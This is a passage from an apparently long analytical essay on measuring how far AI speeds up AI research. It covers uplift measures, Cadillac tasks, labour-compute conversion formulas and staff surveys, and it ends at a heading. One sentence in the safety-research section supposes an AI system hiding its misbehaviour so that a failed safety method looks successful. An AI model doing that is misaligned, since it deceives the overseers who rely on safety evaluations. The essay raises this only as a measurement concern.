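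Suppose one week with AI improves a company's scaffolds as much as six weeks of human work would, but improves its training methods only as much as one week would. The multiplier is 6 for scaffolds and 1 for training. If both count equally, the ordinary average is 3.5 and the geometric average is about 2.4. A company that cares mostly about training would choose a number closer to 1. All of these are reasonable ways to combine the two multipliers, so an estimate is hard to interpret unless the forecaster explains which kinds of progress it covers.

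Measuring everything as savings in compute doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same discovery can save proportionally more in a large experiment than in a small one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With $10^{15}$ operations of training compute, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. A lab whose taste favours ideas that work at scale will therefore get more credit if the test is large.

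A measure of compute savings can also miss improvements in the best result a company can achieve. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark where scoring 50% takes less compute every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to count improvements in the best result. They would like to know how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match 2025 AI systems, as well as how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match 2015 systems. They expect the first number to be larger, but it is harder to measure because old algorithms may never reach the new level, however much compute they use.

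### Discoveries people would never make

Kokotajlo and Lifland illustrate this with chess, arguing that Magnus Carlsen could study the game for billions of years without playing as well as the best programs. If AI systems made scientific discoveries that people could never make on their own, no amount of research time without AI would match a week with it, and the multiplier would be infinite.

AI 2027 concedes that it isn't sure how to count better research as faster research. It shows the multiplier rising to 1,000,000 by 2035, and suggests reading such a number as a mixture of 1,000 in some fields, much more in others and infinity in the rest, which "averages out" to a million. But an ordinary average is infinite if any value in it is infinite, so the million is better understood as meaning that the multiplier has become extremely large.

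The problem also affects the dates in their forecast. If people could never reach a milestone by themselves, the human-only years and the multiplier would both be infinite, and dividing one by the other would give no date. The method works only for progress that people could eventually make by themselves. They could probably make all the progress that today's AI systems contribute to research, but it is much less safe to assume that they could reach artificial superintelligence.

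Forecasters can keep the multiplier finite by counting only results that people could reach without AI. They could fix a target in advance, such as training a model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute, and estimate how long reaching it would take with and without AI. Anything the AI discovered beyond the target would not count, so the multiplier would understate the AI's contribution.

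### Research without a unit of progress

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, which is usually a different aim from getting more capability out of compute. A method that reveals when a model is lying may be very valuable without making the model more capable, in which case it adds nothing to algorithmic progress as Kokotajlo and Lifland define it. A multiplier of 5 therefore doesn't imply that safety research is also five times as fast.

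A similar multiplier for safety could measure how many weeks of human safety research equal one week with AI, but someone would have to judge when the two had achieved the same amount. Baig and colleagues found that even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% afterwards for judgements the researchers felt strongly about. Excluding the closer comparisons as well raised it to 77%. Deciding that one finding is worth exactly three others would be harder still, although finished research may be easier to judge than a proposal.

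Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because it is harder to measure. For instance, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour could make a failed safety method look successful. Better judgement on problems with clear answers might not help safety research much either. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, the benchmark's creators say it is uncertain how well research taste learned on checkable problems carries over to hard-to-check ones.

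Instead of looking for one unit, Chan and colleagues propose tracking several indicators separately for safety and capability research:

| Indicator | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Improvement on safety tasks and on capability tasks | Tests cover mostly software engineering and leave out much of real research |
| Experiments with people, AI, and both together | Gain from AI on each kind of task | Costly, and results depend on the tasks and participants |
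| Staff surveys | Reported speedup in safety teams and in teams that train models | Answers are subjective |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Changes in each team | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |

They recommend that companies begin with the research tasks and the surveys, which are easiest. For example, companies could ask each team how many hours a week AI saves on writing code, designing experiments or analysing data. If teams that train models reported a speedup of 3 and safety teams reported 1.5, that would suggest AI was helping capability research more than safety research.

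However, the difference could also come from how people answer. Chan and colleagues note that staff may overstate the benefit of a new tool because of its novelty, or understate it once they are used to it. If all teams exaggerated by the same factor, the ratio between their answers would still be correct, but a safety team that adopted AI agents later might exaggerate more because the agents are still new to it. People may also stop reporting time saved on work that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of it as part of their job.

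Even accurate answers would show only how much faster each team works. For capability research, companies can compare the answers with another measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track how much less compute they need each year to reach a given score. If staff said they were working three times as fast but the savings in compute grew no faster than before, the company would have reason to doubt that research was speeding up as much as staff thought. Safety teams have no agreed measure of results that could reveal such a discrepancy.

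## Telling a speedup of progress from time saved on tasks

People usually describe how much AI helps them in terms of time. A researcher who spends a day building an analysis tool with an AI agent might say it would have taken four days without one. That can be accurate, but it doesn't mean that the company has a multiplier of 4, or even that the researcher did four times as much useful work. Without AI, the researcher might never have built the tool and instead spent the day on something almost as useful.

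### Three measures of AI's help

A METR note from May 2026 distinguishes three meanings of "uplift", the productivity gain from AI, which differ in the tasks they compare. Old tasks are those a person would do on a typical day before AI is available, such as a workday in 2021. New tasks are those the same person chooses once AI is available, whether or not they use it for all of them.

Uplift on old tasks is the time those tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks. Uplift in value is the value of what the person produces with AI divided by the value of what they would produce without it, where they can choose different tasks in each case.

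In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (sets of code changes that colleagues review), each of which takes an hour. Then AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

With AI, the old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new tasks would take twelve hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The gain in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are when the number of documents stays the same. METR supposes that

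$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}},$$

so doubling both doubles the value, while doubling only the pull requests raises it by 41%.

In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Four hours of coding used to produce 0.8 of a pull request and now produce four. The three measures are much further apart:

| | Pull requests fall from 1 hour to ½ | Pull requests fall from 5 hours to 1 |
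|---|---|---|
| Day's work before AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | 8/6, or +33% | 8/4.8, or +67% |
| Uplift in value | √32/√16, or +41% | √16/√3.2, or +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12/8, or +50% | 24/8, or +200% |

In the second case, the engineer can truthfully say that today's work would have taken three days without AI, but it is worth only 2.24 times as much as a day's work before AI.

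### Why value lies in between, and when it doesn't

In both examples, uplift in value is higher than uplift on old tasks and lower than uplift on new tasks. This follows from the options the engineer passed up. In the first example, the engineer could have used AI to produce 5.33 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which is 1.33 times the old output. The engineer preferred four documents and eight pull requests, so that mix must be worth at least as much.

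Similarly, the engineer without AI could have produced 2.67 documents and 5.33 pull requests, which is two thirds of the new output. The engineer preferred four of each, so the old output must be worth at least two thirds as much as the new output. The value of the engineer's output therefore can't have risen by more than 50%.

Economists use this argument to bound changes in the cost of living when shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) applies it to working time and gives the conditions under which it holds. Doing twice as much of every task must produce twice the value, and people must divide their time to produce the most value, which requires accurate beliefs about how much AI helps with each task.

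Real people may not meet these conditions. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, thinks that coding is often more fun with AI, so people may do more of it than is useful. Suppose the engineer in the first example spends seven hours a day on pull requests and produces 14 of them, but only one document. This work would have taken 15 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 88%. Yet the value of the day's work falls from 4 to √14, or about 3.7.

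Uplift on new tasks can be lower than uplift on old tasks. METR notes that people may choose tasks partly to learn for the future. If the engineer spends six hours practising with AI on documents, where it doesn't save time yet, they finish six documents and four pull requests that day. This work would have taken ten hours without AI, so the uplift is 25%, compared with 33% on the old tasks.

Tasks also have no natural boundaries, which makes all three measures somewhat subjective. One person may count "write the training script" as a single task, while another may split it into the part AI wrote in a minute and the part that took a day to debug.

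### How easily people can switch tasks

The gain in value depends on how well one kind of work can substitute for another. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculates the gain when AI makes tasks that take 10% of a person's time five times as fast. The result depends on whether the 10% refers to the person's time before AI or now.

| How the person responds | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time now |
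|---|---|---|
| Does all tasks in the same proportions as before | 8.7% | 40% |
| Spends the same share of time on the faster tasks | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Switches strongly towards the faster tasks | 40% | 8.7% |

In the last row, the elasticity of substitution is 2. This means that when a task becomes 1% quicker relative to other work, the person does about 2% more of it relative to that work.

The columns run in opposite directions because people who now spend 10% of their time on the tasks AI speeds up could have spent very different shares on them before AI. A person who always does tasks in fixed proportions must have spent about 36% of their time on them, so AI has freed a lot of time. A person who switches easily between tasks must have spent only about 2%, so AI has mostly sped up work they hardly did. A forecaster can work out which case is closest from the old and new shares together,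 but not from a survey of only how people spend their time now.

Some estimates combine old and new tasks. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory estimated that Anthropic's chatbot Claude raises productivity by roughly 17%. They took the share of work it affects (about 11%) from a standard list of occupational tasks, and the speedup (about five times) from conversations with Claude. METR objects that people use Claude for the parts of their work where it helps most. For instance, a translator may translate one paragraph five times as fast with Claude without the rest of the job speeding up that much. An estimate based on old tasks would normally be too low, but METR thinks this one is probably too high because its speedup comes from new tasks.

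### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham compares AI to a drop in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, with other car prices unchanged. Someone who would have bought the Toyota gets a better car for the same money. But they haven't gained the full amount by which the price fell, because they wouldn't have paid the old price for a Cadillac. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people do only because AI has made them faster, and that add much less value than you would estimate from the time saved.

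For example, suppose a researcher could use three interactive dashboards for exploring data. The first would be worth two hours of her time, the second one hour and the third half an hour. Each would take ten hours to build by hand, so she builds none. With AI, each takes 15 minutes and she builds all three. The dashboards are worth 3.5 hours to her and take 45 minutes to build, so she gains 2 hours and 45 minutes. Comparing the build times with and without AI would put the saving at more than 29 hours.

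Cunningham and Whitfill make the same point with a demand curve, which shows how much of a task people do depending on how long each unit of it takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old and new times per unit. Uplift on new tasks instead multiplies the full time saved per unit by the amount people do now, as if they would have done just as much at the old speed. For a task that people hardly did before, this can overstate the gain by an arbitrarily large factor.

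In an example from his own research, Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours without it. He would then seem to do almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of about 99% on new tasks. If he had also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI, he would have finished one roughly every 96 working days. On that assumption, AI would have sped up his old tasks by only 1% and raised the value of his work by about 5%.

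People's choices put some limits on the value of a Cadillac task. Kwa argues that people wouldn't do one unless it were worth the time it takes with AI. If a task takes one hour with AI instead of 25 by hand, it must be worth at least one hour of other work, which is 4% of the time it would take by hand. It must also be worth less than 25 hours, or people would have done it without AI. This range is very wide, so an evaluator would need to ask what the task was for. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies in a project and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check.

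Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated on average that they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their work with Claude. Not all of this extra work consists of Cadillac tasks. Some employees used Claude for testing and documentation, and one researcher ran many copies at once to explore different approaches to a problem. If one of those approaches leads to a better training method, the extra work may be worth more than anything it replaced. So it would be wrong to subtract 27% from a reported speedup, or to assume that the extra work was worth nothing.

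### From one task to a working day

METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 transcripts of seven of its technical staff using the coding tool Claude Code in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful results without AI. METR then divided this by the time the staff spent, which it inferred from when they typed messages. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person.

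METR considers these figures a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. The language model's time estimates were longer than human ones in most of the 34 cases where METR could compare them. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that 3.5 of them wouldn't have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand. The person with the largest time savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, but METR doesn't know whether the additional tasks were as valuable as the rest.

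The transcripts also leave out most of the work that people do without AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding four times as fast with AI and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks for the whole day is 2.5. The researcher's old tasks would take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6. If coding and meetings contribute to value in the same way as pull requests and documents in METR's earlier example, the value of the day only doubles (√4 = 2), even though the coding would have taken four times as long without AI.

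People also give higher numbers when asked about speed than when asked about value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found a median speedup of 3, compared with medians of 1.4 to 2 on its questions about value. Other surveys don't specify whether answers should measure speed or value. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered answers such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". Someone who finished twice as many tasks, half of them low-value dashboards, could reasonably choose a high or low answer.

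### The same work without AI

Greenblatt defines "current work acceleration" as how much slower a company would have been if it had done all of last week's work without AI. This is uplift on new tasks, applied to a whole company. The definition comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about a survey of staff who used Anthropic's Mythos model.

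A company that lost access to AI would change what it worked on, dropping most of the dashboards and writing code by hand only where it mattered. Current work acceleration therefore overstates how much the company would lose, as long as people choose their tasks sensibly. Greenblatt distinguishes it from serial labour acceleration, the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is with AI. Because the faster staff could choose their own tasks, serial labour acceleration is closer to uplift in value.

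### The share of code written by AI

Companies also report what share of their code AI writes, but this isn't a measure of uplift at all. It describes how people and AI divide the work, without comparing the result with what people would have done alone. Consider three engineers who each used to write 100 lines of code a day, and for whom AI now writes 90% of the lines:

- The first still writes 100 useful lines, and AI adds 900 equally useful ones.
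- The second also writes 100 useful lines, but the 900 lines from AI are for tools that hardly anyone needs.
- The third writes 10 lines and AI writes 90, but checking them takes all the time saved.

The first engineer produces ten times as much useful code as before, the second slightly more, and the third the same amount. Even the first may not be ten times as productive overall, since engineers also plan, review and discuss their work.

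The share also depends on which code the company counts. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and he later said this had come true within Anthropic. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt disagreed. From what he had heard, AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% if all code that was at all useful counted, including scripts that people run once.

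Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of merged code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader replied that engineers are still responsible for the quality of merged code and that a gain below fourfold would be surprising. They disagree about how useful the extra code is, which AI's share of merged code doesn't measure. Greenblatt still thinks the share is worth tracking, since it is easier to measure than the speedup and gives some indication of it.

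The share also stops being informative once it approaches 100%. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted an AI developer who said AI already did all of his coding. His share can't go higher, but his productivity could still rise a great deal as the models improve. Counting lines of code avoids that ceiling but still includes low-value code. Anthropic calls its own eightfold increase in merged code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

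### From a person's output to a company's progress

Uplift in value solves the problem of Cadillac tasks, but it still isn't the multiplier. METR's survey defined value as whatever respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. At an AI company, that could include a better product, a safety test or a clearer report for customers, none of which necessarily adds to algorithmic progress.

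Even if everyone works on better algorithms, the company may gain less than its researchers' individual gains suggest. Suppose AI lets one researcher prepare twice as many promising experiments as before. The researcher gets a larger share of the company's experiment compute and makes twice as much progress, partly because colleagues run fewer experiments. If AI helps every researcher equally, they all compete for the same compute. The company can choose from more proposals, so it makes more progress, but probably less than twice as much.

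Individual answers can also be too low. A researcher who imagines losing AI may assume that colleagues keep it and will still maintain tools and fix bugs as quickly as they do now. In the multiplier's baseline nobody has AI, so those colleagues would be slower too.

METR acknowledges that value uplift is only a proxy for the effect on overall AI progress and leaves out, for example, autonomous research by AI and changes in how companies organise their work. METR also says it doesn't know how to convert individual answers into an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI progress. Averaging the answers more carefully wouldn't solve this, because the speedup also depends on how the company's staff and compute work together.

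## Converting faster researchers into faster progress

If everyone at an AI company had ideas, wrote code and read results four times as fast, the company's research would speed up by less than a factor of four, because it would still have the same chips for its experiments. AI help has a similar effect because it adds to a company's labour without adding to its experiment compute, so the multiplier is normally smaller than the speedup of the staff. How much smaller depends on the kind of labour speedup and on how much research progress depends on compute.

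### Faster staff or more staff

Serial labour acceleration is how much faster a company's staff would have to work to make up for having no AI. The speedup applies to everything they do, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt explains that if the factor is 4, the company would be equally happy with its present staff and AI, or with the same people working four times as fast without AI. Kwa calls this "researcher uplift".

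Parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the staff would have to grow instead. When Greenblatt defines the term in his Redwood Research post, he assumes that new staff have the same mix of skills as current employees and know the company equally well.

Making researchers faster speeds up progress more than increasing their number by the same factor. If each step of a project depends on the one before, ten people can't do all the steps at once, but one person working ten times as fast can finish the project in a tenth of the time. A larger staff also duplicates some work and spends more time on coordination.

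In the AI Futures Model, serial acceleration is the square root of parallel acceleration. Having four times the staff is therefore equivalent to having the same staff work twice as fast, and matching a fourfold increase in speed would take 16 times the staff. Forethought raises the number of researchers to the power 0.6 instead of 0.5, so matching that fourfold increase would take only about ten times the staff.

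These powers are based on reasoning about people, and AI systems may be easier to organise in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens after AI takes over AI research if parallel work has no limit, a soft limit or a hard limit. A soft limit would slow an explosion of progress, while a hard one would prevent it. The paper also notes that AI could speed up research without adding more simulated researchers, for example by developing research taste much more quickly than people do.

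### The conversion formula

If a company's staff worked twice as fast and it also had twice the experiment compute, it could do the same research in half the time. Greenblatt starts from this idea and assumes that

$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} = \text{labour}^{a} \times \text{compute}^{1-a}.$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. The exponent $a$ measures how much progress depends on labour, so 1% more labour raises the pace by about $a$%.

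The multiplier compares a company with and without AI while compute stays the same, so compute cancels out:

$$\text{multiplier} = (\text{serial labour acceleration})^{a}.$$

With $a = 0.5$, a serial acceleration of 4 gives a multiplier of 2. Under the square-root rule, a parallel acceleration of 4 is equivalent to a serial acceleration of 2, so it gives a multiplier of about 1.4.

AI agents also run on chips that the company could have used for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents took 30% of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments, the multiplier of 2 would fall to about 1.7. A comparison of the whole company's productivity with and without AI already includes this loss, but an estimate based only on what the agents produce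 leaves it out.

### Where the growth models differ

Forethought's growth model adds a term for ideas getting harder to find. A simplified version is

$$g = L^{a}\, C^{1-a}\, S^{-\beta},$$

where $g$ is the growth rate of software efficiency, $L$ is labour, $C$ is experiment compute, $S$ is the efficiency already reached, and $\beta$ determines how quickly improvements get harder. At any given moment, the companies with and without AI start from the same efficiency, so $S$ cancels out too and the conversion formula still holds.

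Forethought uses $a = 0.5$ for its scenario in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each researcher. The extra speed multiplies the pace by $30^{0.5}$, or about 5.5. The extra copies multiply it by $30^{0.6 \times 0.5}$, or about 2.8. Together they make software progress about 15 times as fast, although total labour has grown 900-fold. Forethought compared this result with several other estimates and chose a more cautious median of 8.

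Davidson's 2023 model has a similar growth equation but calculates the labour speedup from the tasks AI can do. Spending on research and chips also rises in his simulation as AI becomes more valuable, so a user would have to separate the effect of AI help from the effect of the extra spending to get the multiplier.

In the AI Futures Model, coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company runs, and research effort is that number multiplied by research taste. Doubling research taste therefore doubles research effort, whereas doubling coding speed adds much less because the experiments still need compute. A model with a single exponent for all labour can't represent this difference.

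Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) departs furthest from the formula, because its input is money. Software efficiency grows according to

$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = \theta\, S^{-\phi}\, I^{\lambda},$$

where $I$ is total investment in software research, $\theta$ sets the overall productivity of that investment, $\phi$ determines how much harder improvements get and $\lambda$ determines how much faster progress becomes when investment rises. A further term slows progress as software approaches its theoretical limit.

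Epoch AI chose investment to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and because the number of people matters less as AI takes over research. Users who expect human researchers to remain a bottleneck can choose a lower $\lambda$. However, the equation has no term for a labour speedup. In GATE, AI speeds up software progress by making the economy richer and further investment more worthwhile. Much of the extra money buys chips, whose effect the multiplier excludes.

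### From algorithmic progress to overall progress

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for its Mythos Preview model reported a productivity gain of about 4x, based on a staff survey. Greenblatt doubted that this was a serial labour acceleration of 4, but he worked out what would follow if it were. His best guess for $a$ is 0.55, which gives

$$4^{0.55} \approx 2.14.$$

Algorithmic progress would be a little more than twice as fast (Greenblatt rounds the figure to 2.15). For overall AI progress, he assumes that algorithms supply two thirds and that growth in training compute, which AI help doesn't accelerate, supplies the rest:

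$$\frac{2}{3} \times 2.14 + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.76.$$

This is close to the doubling of overall progress that Anthropic uses as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated research.

Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table gives the results for all three values. Its last column uses Forethought's assumption that half of overall progress comes from algorithms.

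| Exponent $a$ | Algorithmic progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed to double algorithmic progress | Labour needed to double overall progress | The same, if algorithms supply half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 10x | 21x | 39x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |

With labour at 4x, the estimate of overall progress ranges from 1.3x to 2.1x, depending on the exponent $a$. The exponent has a much larger effect on the labour needed to reach a target. Doubling overall progress could require staff to work 3.7 times as fast or 21 times as fast, depending only on $a$.

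The table also helps explain why people give such different figures for the labour speedup needed to double progress. With Greenblatt's exponent, 3.5x labour doubles algorithmic progress and 5.3x doubles overall progress. Both figures follow from the same view of how research works, so they seem to disagree only when someone quotes them without saying which kind of progress they mean.

Greenblatt understands that the AI Futures Model would require about 8x labour to double overall progress. His own formula, which he describes as a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, gives 5.3x. If algorithms account for half of progress instead of two thirds, his formula gives 7.4x. The gap between 5.3x and 8x is therefore small compared with the uncertainty about either number.

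Anthropic's system card gave a much higher figure, estimating that doubling overall progress would take "uplift roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate if uplift means serial labour acceleration. Under his formula, a 40x labour acceleration would produce 7.6x algorithmic progress and 5.4x overall progress.

Anthropic could get 40x by assuming an exponent of 0.3 and that algorithms supply half of progress, the least favourable assumptions in the table. It could also have meant parallel acceleration. Under the square-root rule, having 40 times the staff is like having the same staff work 6.3 times as fast, which would slightly more than double overall progress on Greenblatt's numbers. Or the survey's 4x may exaggerate how much AI helps, so survey answers might have to reach 40x before progress actually doubled.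 Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately.

The conversion also affects estimates of whether AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues find that it could if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If AI made research four times as productive over that range, the gain was about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

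Cunningham and colleagues think the 4x is very likely too high, and note that research output tends to rise less than people's speed on tasks. If the 4x is a serial labour acceleration, converting it with an exponent of 0.55 lowers the gain from 9% to about 5% per point, which is further below the threshold.

### What the exponent is based on

One way to estimate $a$ is to look at how companies divide their research spending between labour and compute. If an extra million dollars would produce more progress when spent on salaries than on chips, a company should spend more on salaries, and vice versa. With a Cobb-Douglas function, a company that has found the best balance spends a share $a$ of its research budget on labour. Cunningham and colleagues note that if companies don't balance their spending well, the share still reflects what they believe about the value of labour and compute.

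*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this method to get an exponent of 0.7 from US data, in which labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending. But those data cover research of all kinds, most of which needs far less compute than AI research does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training AI models. With an exponent of one third, 4x labour would give a multiplier of about 1.6.

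Researchers' own expectations suggest a higher exponent. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. In the formula, $0.1^{1-a} = 0.6$, so $a$ is about 0.78 and 4x labour gives a multiplier of about 2.9. The gap between the two methods' estimates is wider than the range Greenblatt considers plausible. Both methods are weak, because companies don't publish how their research budgets divide between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and the researchers were guessing about a situation they hadn't experienced.

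### Whether labour can replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that $a$ stays the same however much labour a company has. Doubling the speed of the staff therefore always brings the same percentage gain, even if they are already a thousand times as fast as before. People who expect compute to be a bottleneck find this implausible, since a company with enough labour would eventually be able to do nothing but wait for its chips to finish running experiments.

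A more general function allows for that possibility. It has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), written $\sigma$, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If the serial labour acceleration is $X$, the multiplier is

$$\left(a X^{\rho} + 1 - a\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas formula. When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and labour can increasingly make up for a shortage of chips. When $\sigma$ is below 1, they are complements, and the multiplier has a ceiling however fast the staff become. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with compute as the part of the process that doesn't get faster.

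The table uses $a = 0.55$ for the company before AI speeds up its labour. The value 0.87 corresponds to the median assumption in the AI Futures Model, which treats labour and compute as slight complements.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Multiplier with 4x labour | Multiplier with 100x labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.87 | 2.1 | 8.4 | about 170 |
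| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.1 | 12.6 | none |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 2.5 | 41 | none |

At 4x labour, the elasticity makes only a moderate difference to the multiplier unless labour and compute are almost perfect complements. At 100x labour, the multiplier ranges from about 2 to about 41 depending on the elasticity, so the dispute matters most for forecasts of very capable AI systems. Greenblatt thinks research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a function with strong complements, but he trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

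Researchers with more time could plausibly use less compute by choosing experiments more carefully and testing ideas at a small scale first. But researchers may only be able to confirm some ideas with experiments almost as large as the company's biggest training runs, and thinking can't replace those experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies spend their money. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have used much more compute per employee as a result.

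They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. But the largest training runs also grew during those years, so experiments near that size also needed more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, replacing a company's raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run. The cost of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. In theory an elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and large experiments appeared to be perfect complements.

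Whitfill and Wu think an explosion of software progress on fixed hardware is plausible if the elasticity is above 1. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. If the true ratio was different but constant, the elasticity would be unaffected, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable because the assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

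Labour and large experiments are also unlikely to be perfect complements. If they were, extra researchers would have added nothing to progress unless companies could also run more of these experiments. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic grew their staff two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Some of the new employees worked on products, but the companies presumably expected their new researchers to be useful.

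The evidence for substitutes depends on the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 1.49. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, just on the side of complements. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but the difference between 0.89 and 2.58 is large enough to matter for a forecast.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which presents a growth model, acknowledges that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves a full account of compute to future research.

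Cunningham and colleagues would ideally like companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest replacing some of the human labour with AI labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers could help distinguish between the two functions. Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times as much progress with twice the researchers and 1.4 times as much with twice the compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, doubling both should give 1.3 × 1.4, or about 1.8 times as much. An answer of 2 would suggest that labour and compute are complements, since each becomes more useful when the company has more of the other. The answer about compute would also give an estimate of the exponent, since $2^{1-a} = 1.4$ means that $a$ is about 0.51. However, the choice of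 function matters most for the 100-fold increases in forecasts of future AI, and doubling resources is a small change by comparison.

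## Asking lab staff for the present multiplier

To convert a labour speedup into a multiplier, a forecaster first needs to know the speedup. Nobody has measured it directly for a whole company, so forecasters, evaluators and AI companies have asked lab staff to estimate it. Typical answers from late 2024 to spring 2026 range from about 1.2 to 4. AI improved a great deal in that time, but the surveys also asked about different quantities, and some respondents misunderstood the question.

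### AI 2027's five answers

AI 2027's survey asked for the multiplier directly, in an optional question about the "productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress" due to AI, compared with having no AI from after 2022. Respondents were supposed to answer for their whole company. Five current or former researchers at leading AI companies replied between November 2024 and March 2025, most of them in November. They answered 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.

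Lifland's accounts of the survey differ slightly. He has described it as a late-2024 survey of four researchers with a median estimate of 1.15, and has also said that four researchers estimated about 1.1 to 1.2. When a reader asked about the dates, he listed all five answers, which have a median of 1.2.

The lowest answer came last, from a former researcher, so it may not have been counted at first. Without it, the median is 1.25. Leaving out the 2 instead gives 1.175, and no other four answers have a median closer to 1.15. With so few people, dropping one answer can move the estimated gain from 20% to 17.5% or 25%.

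### How 1.2 became 1.05

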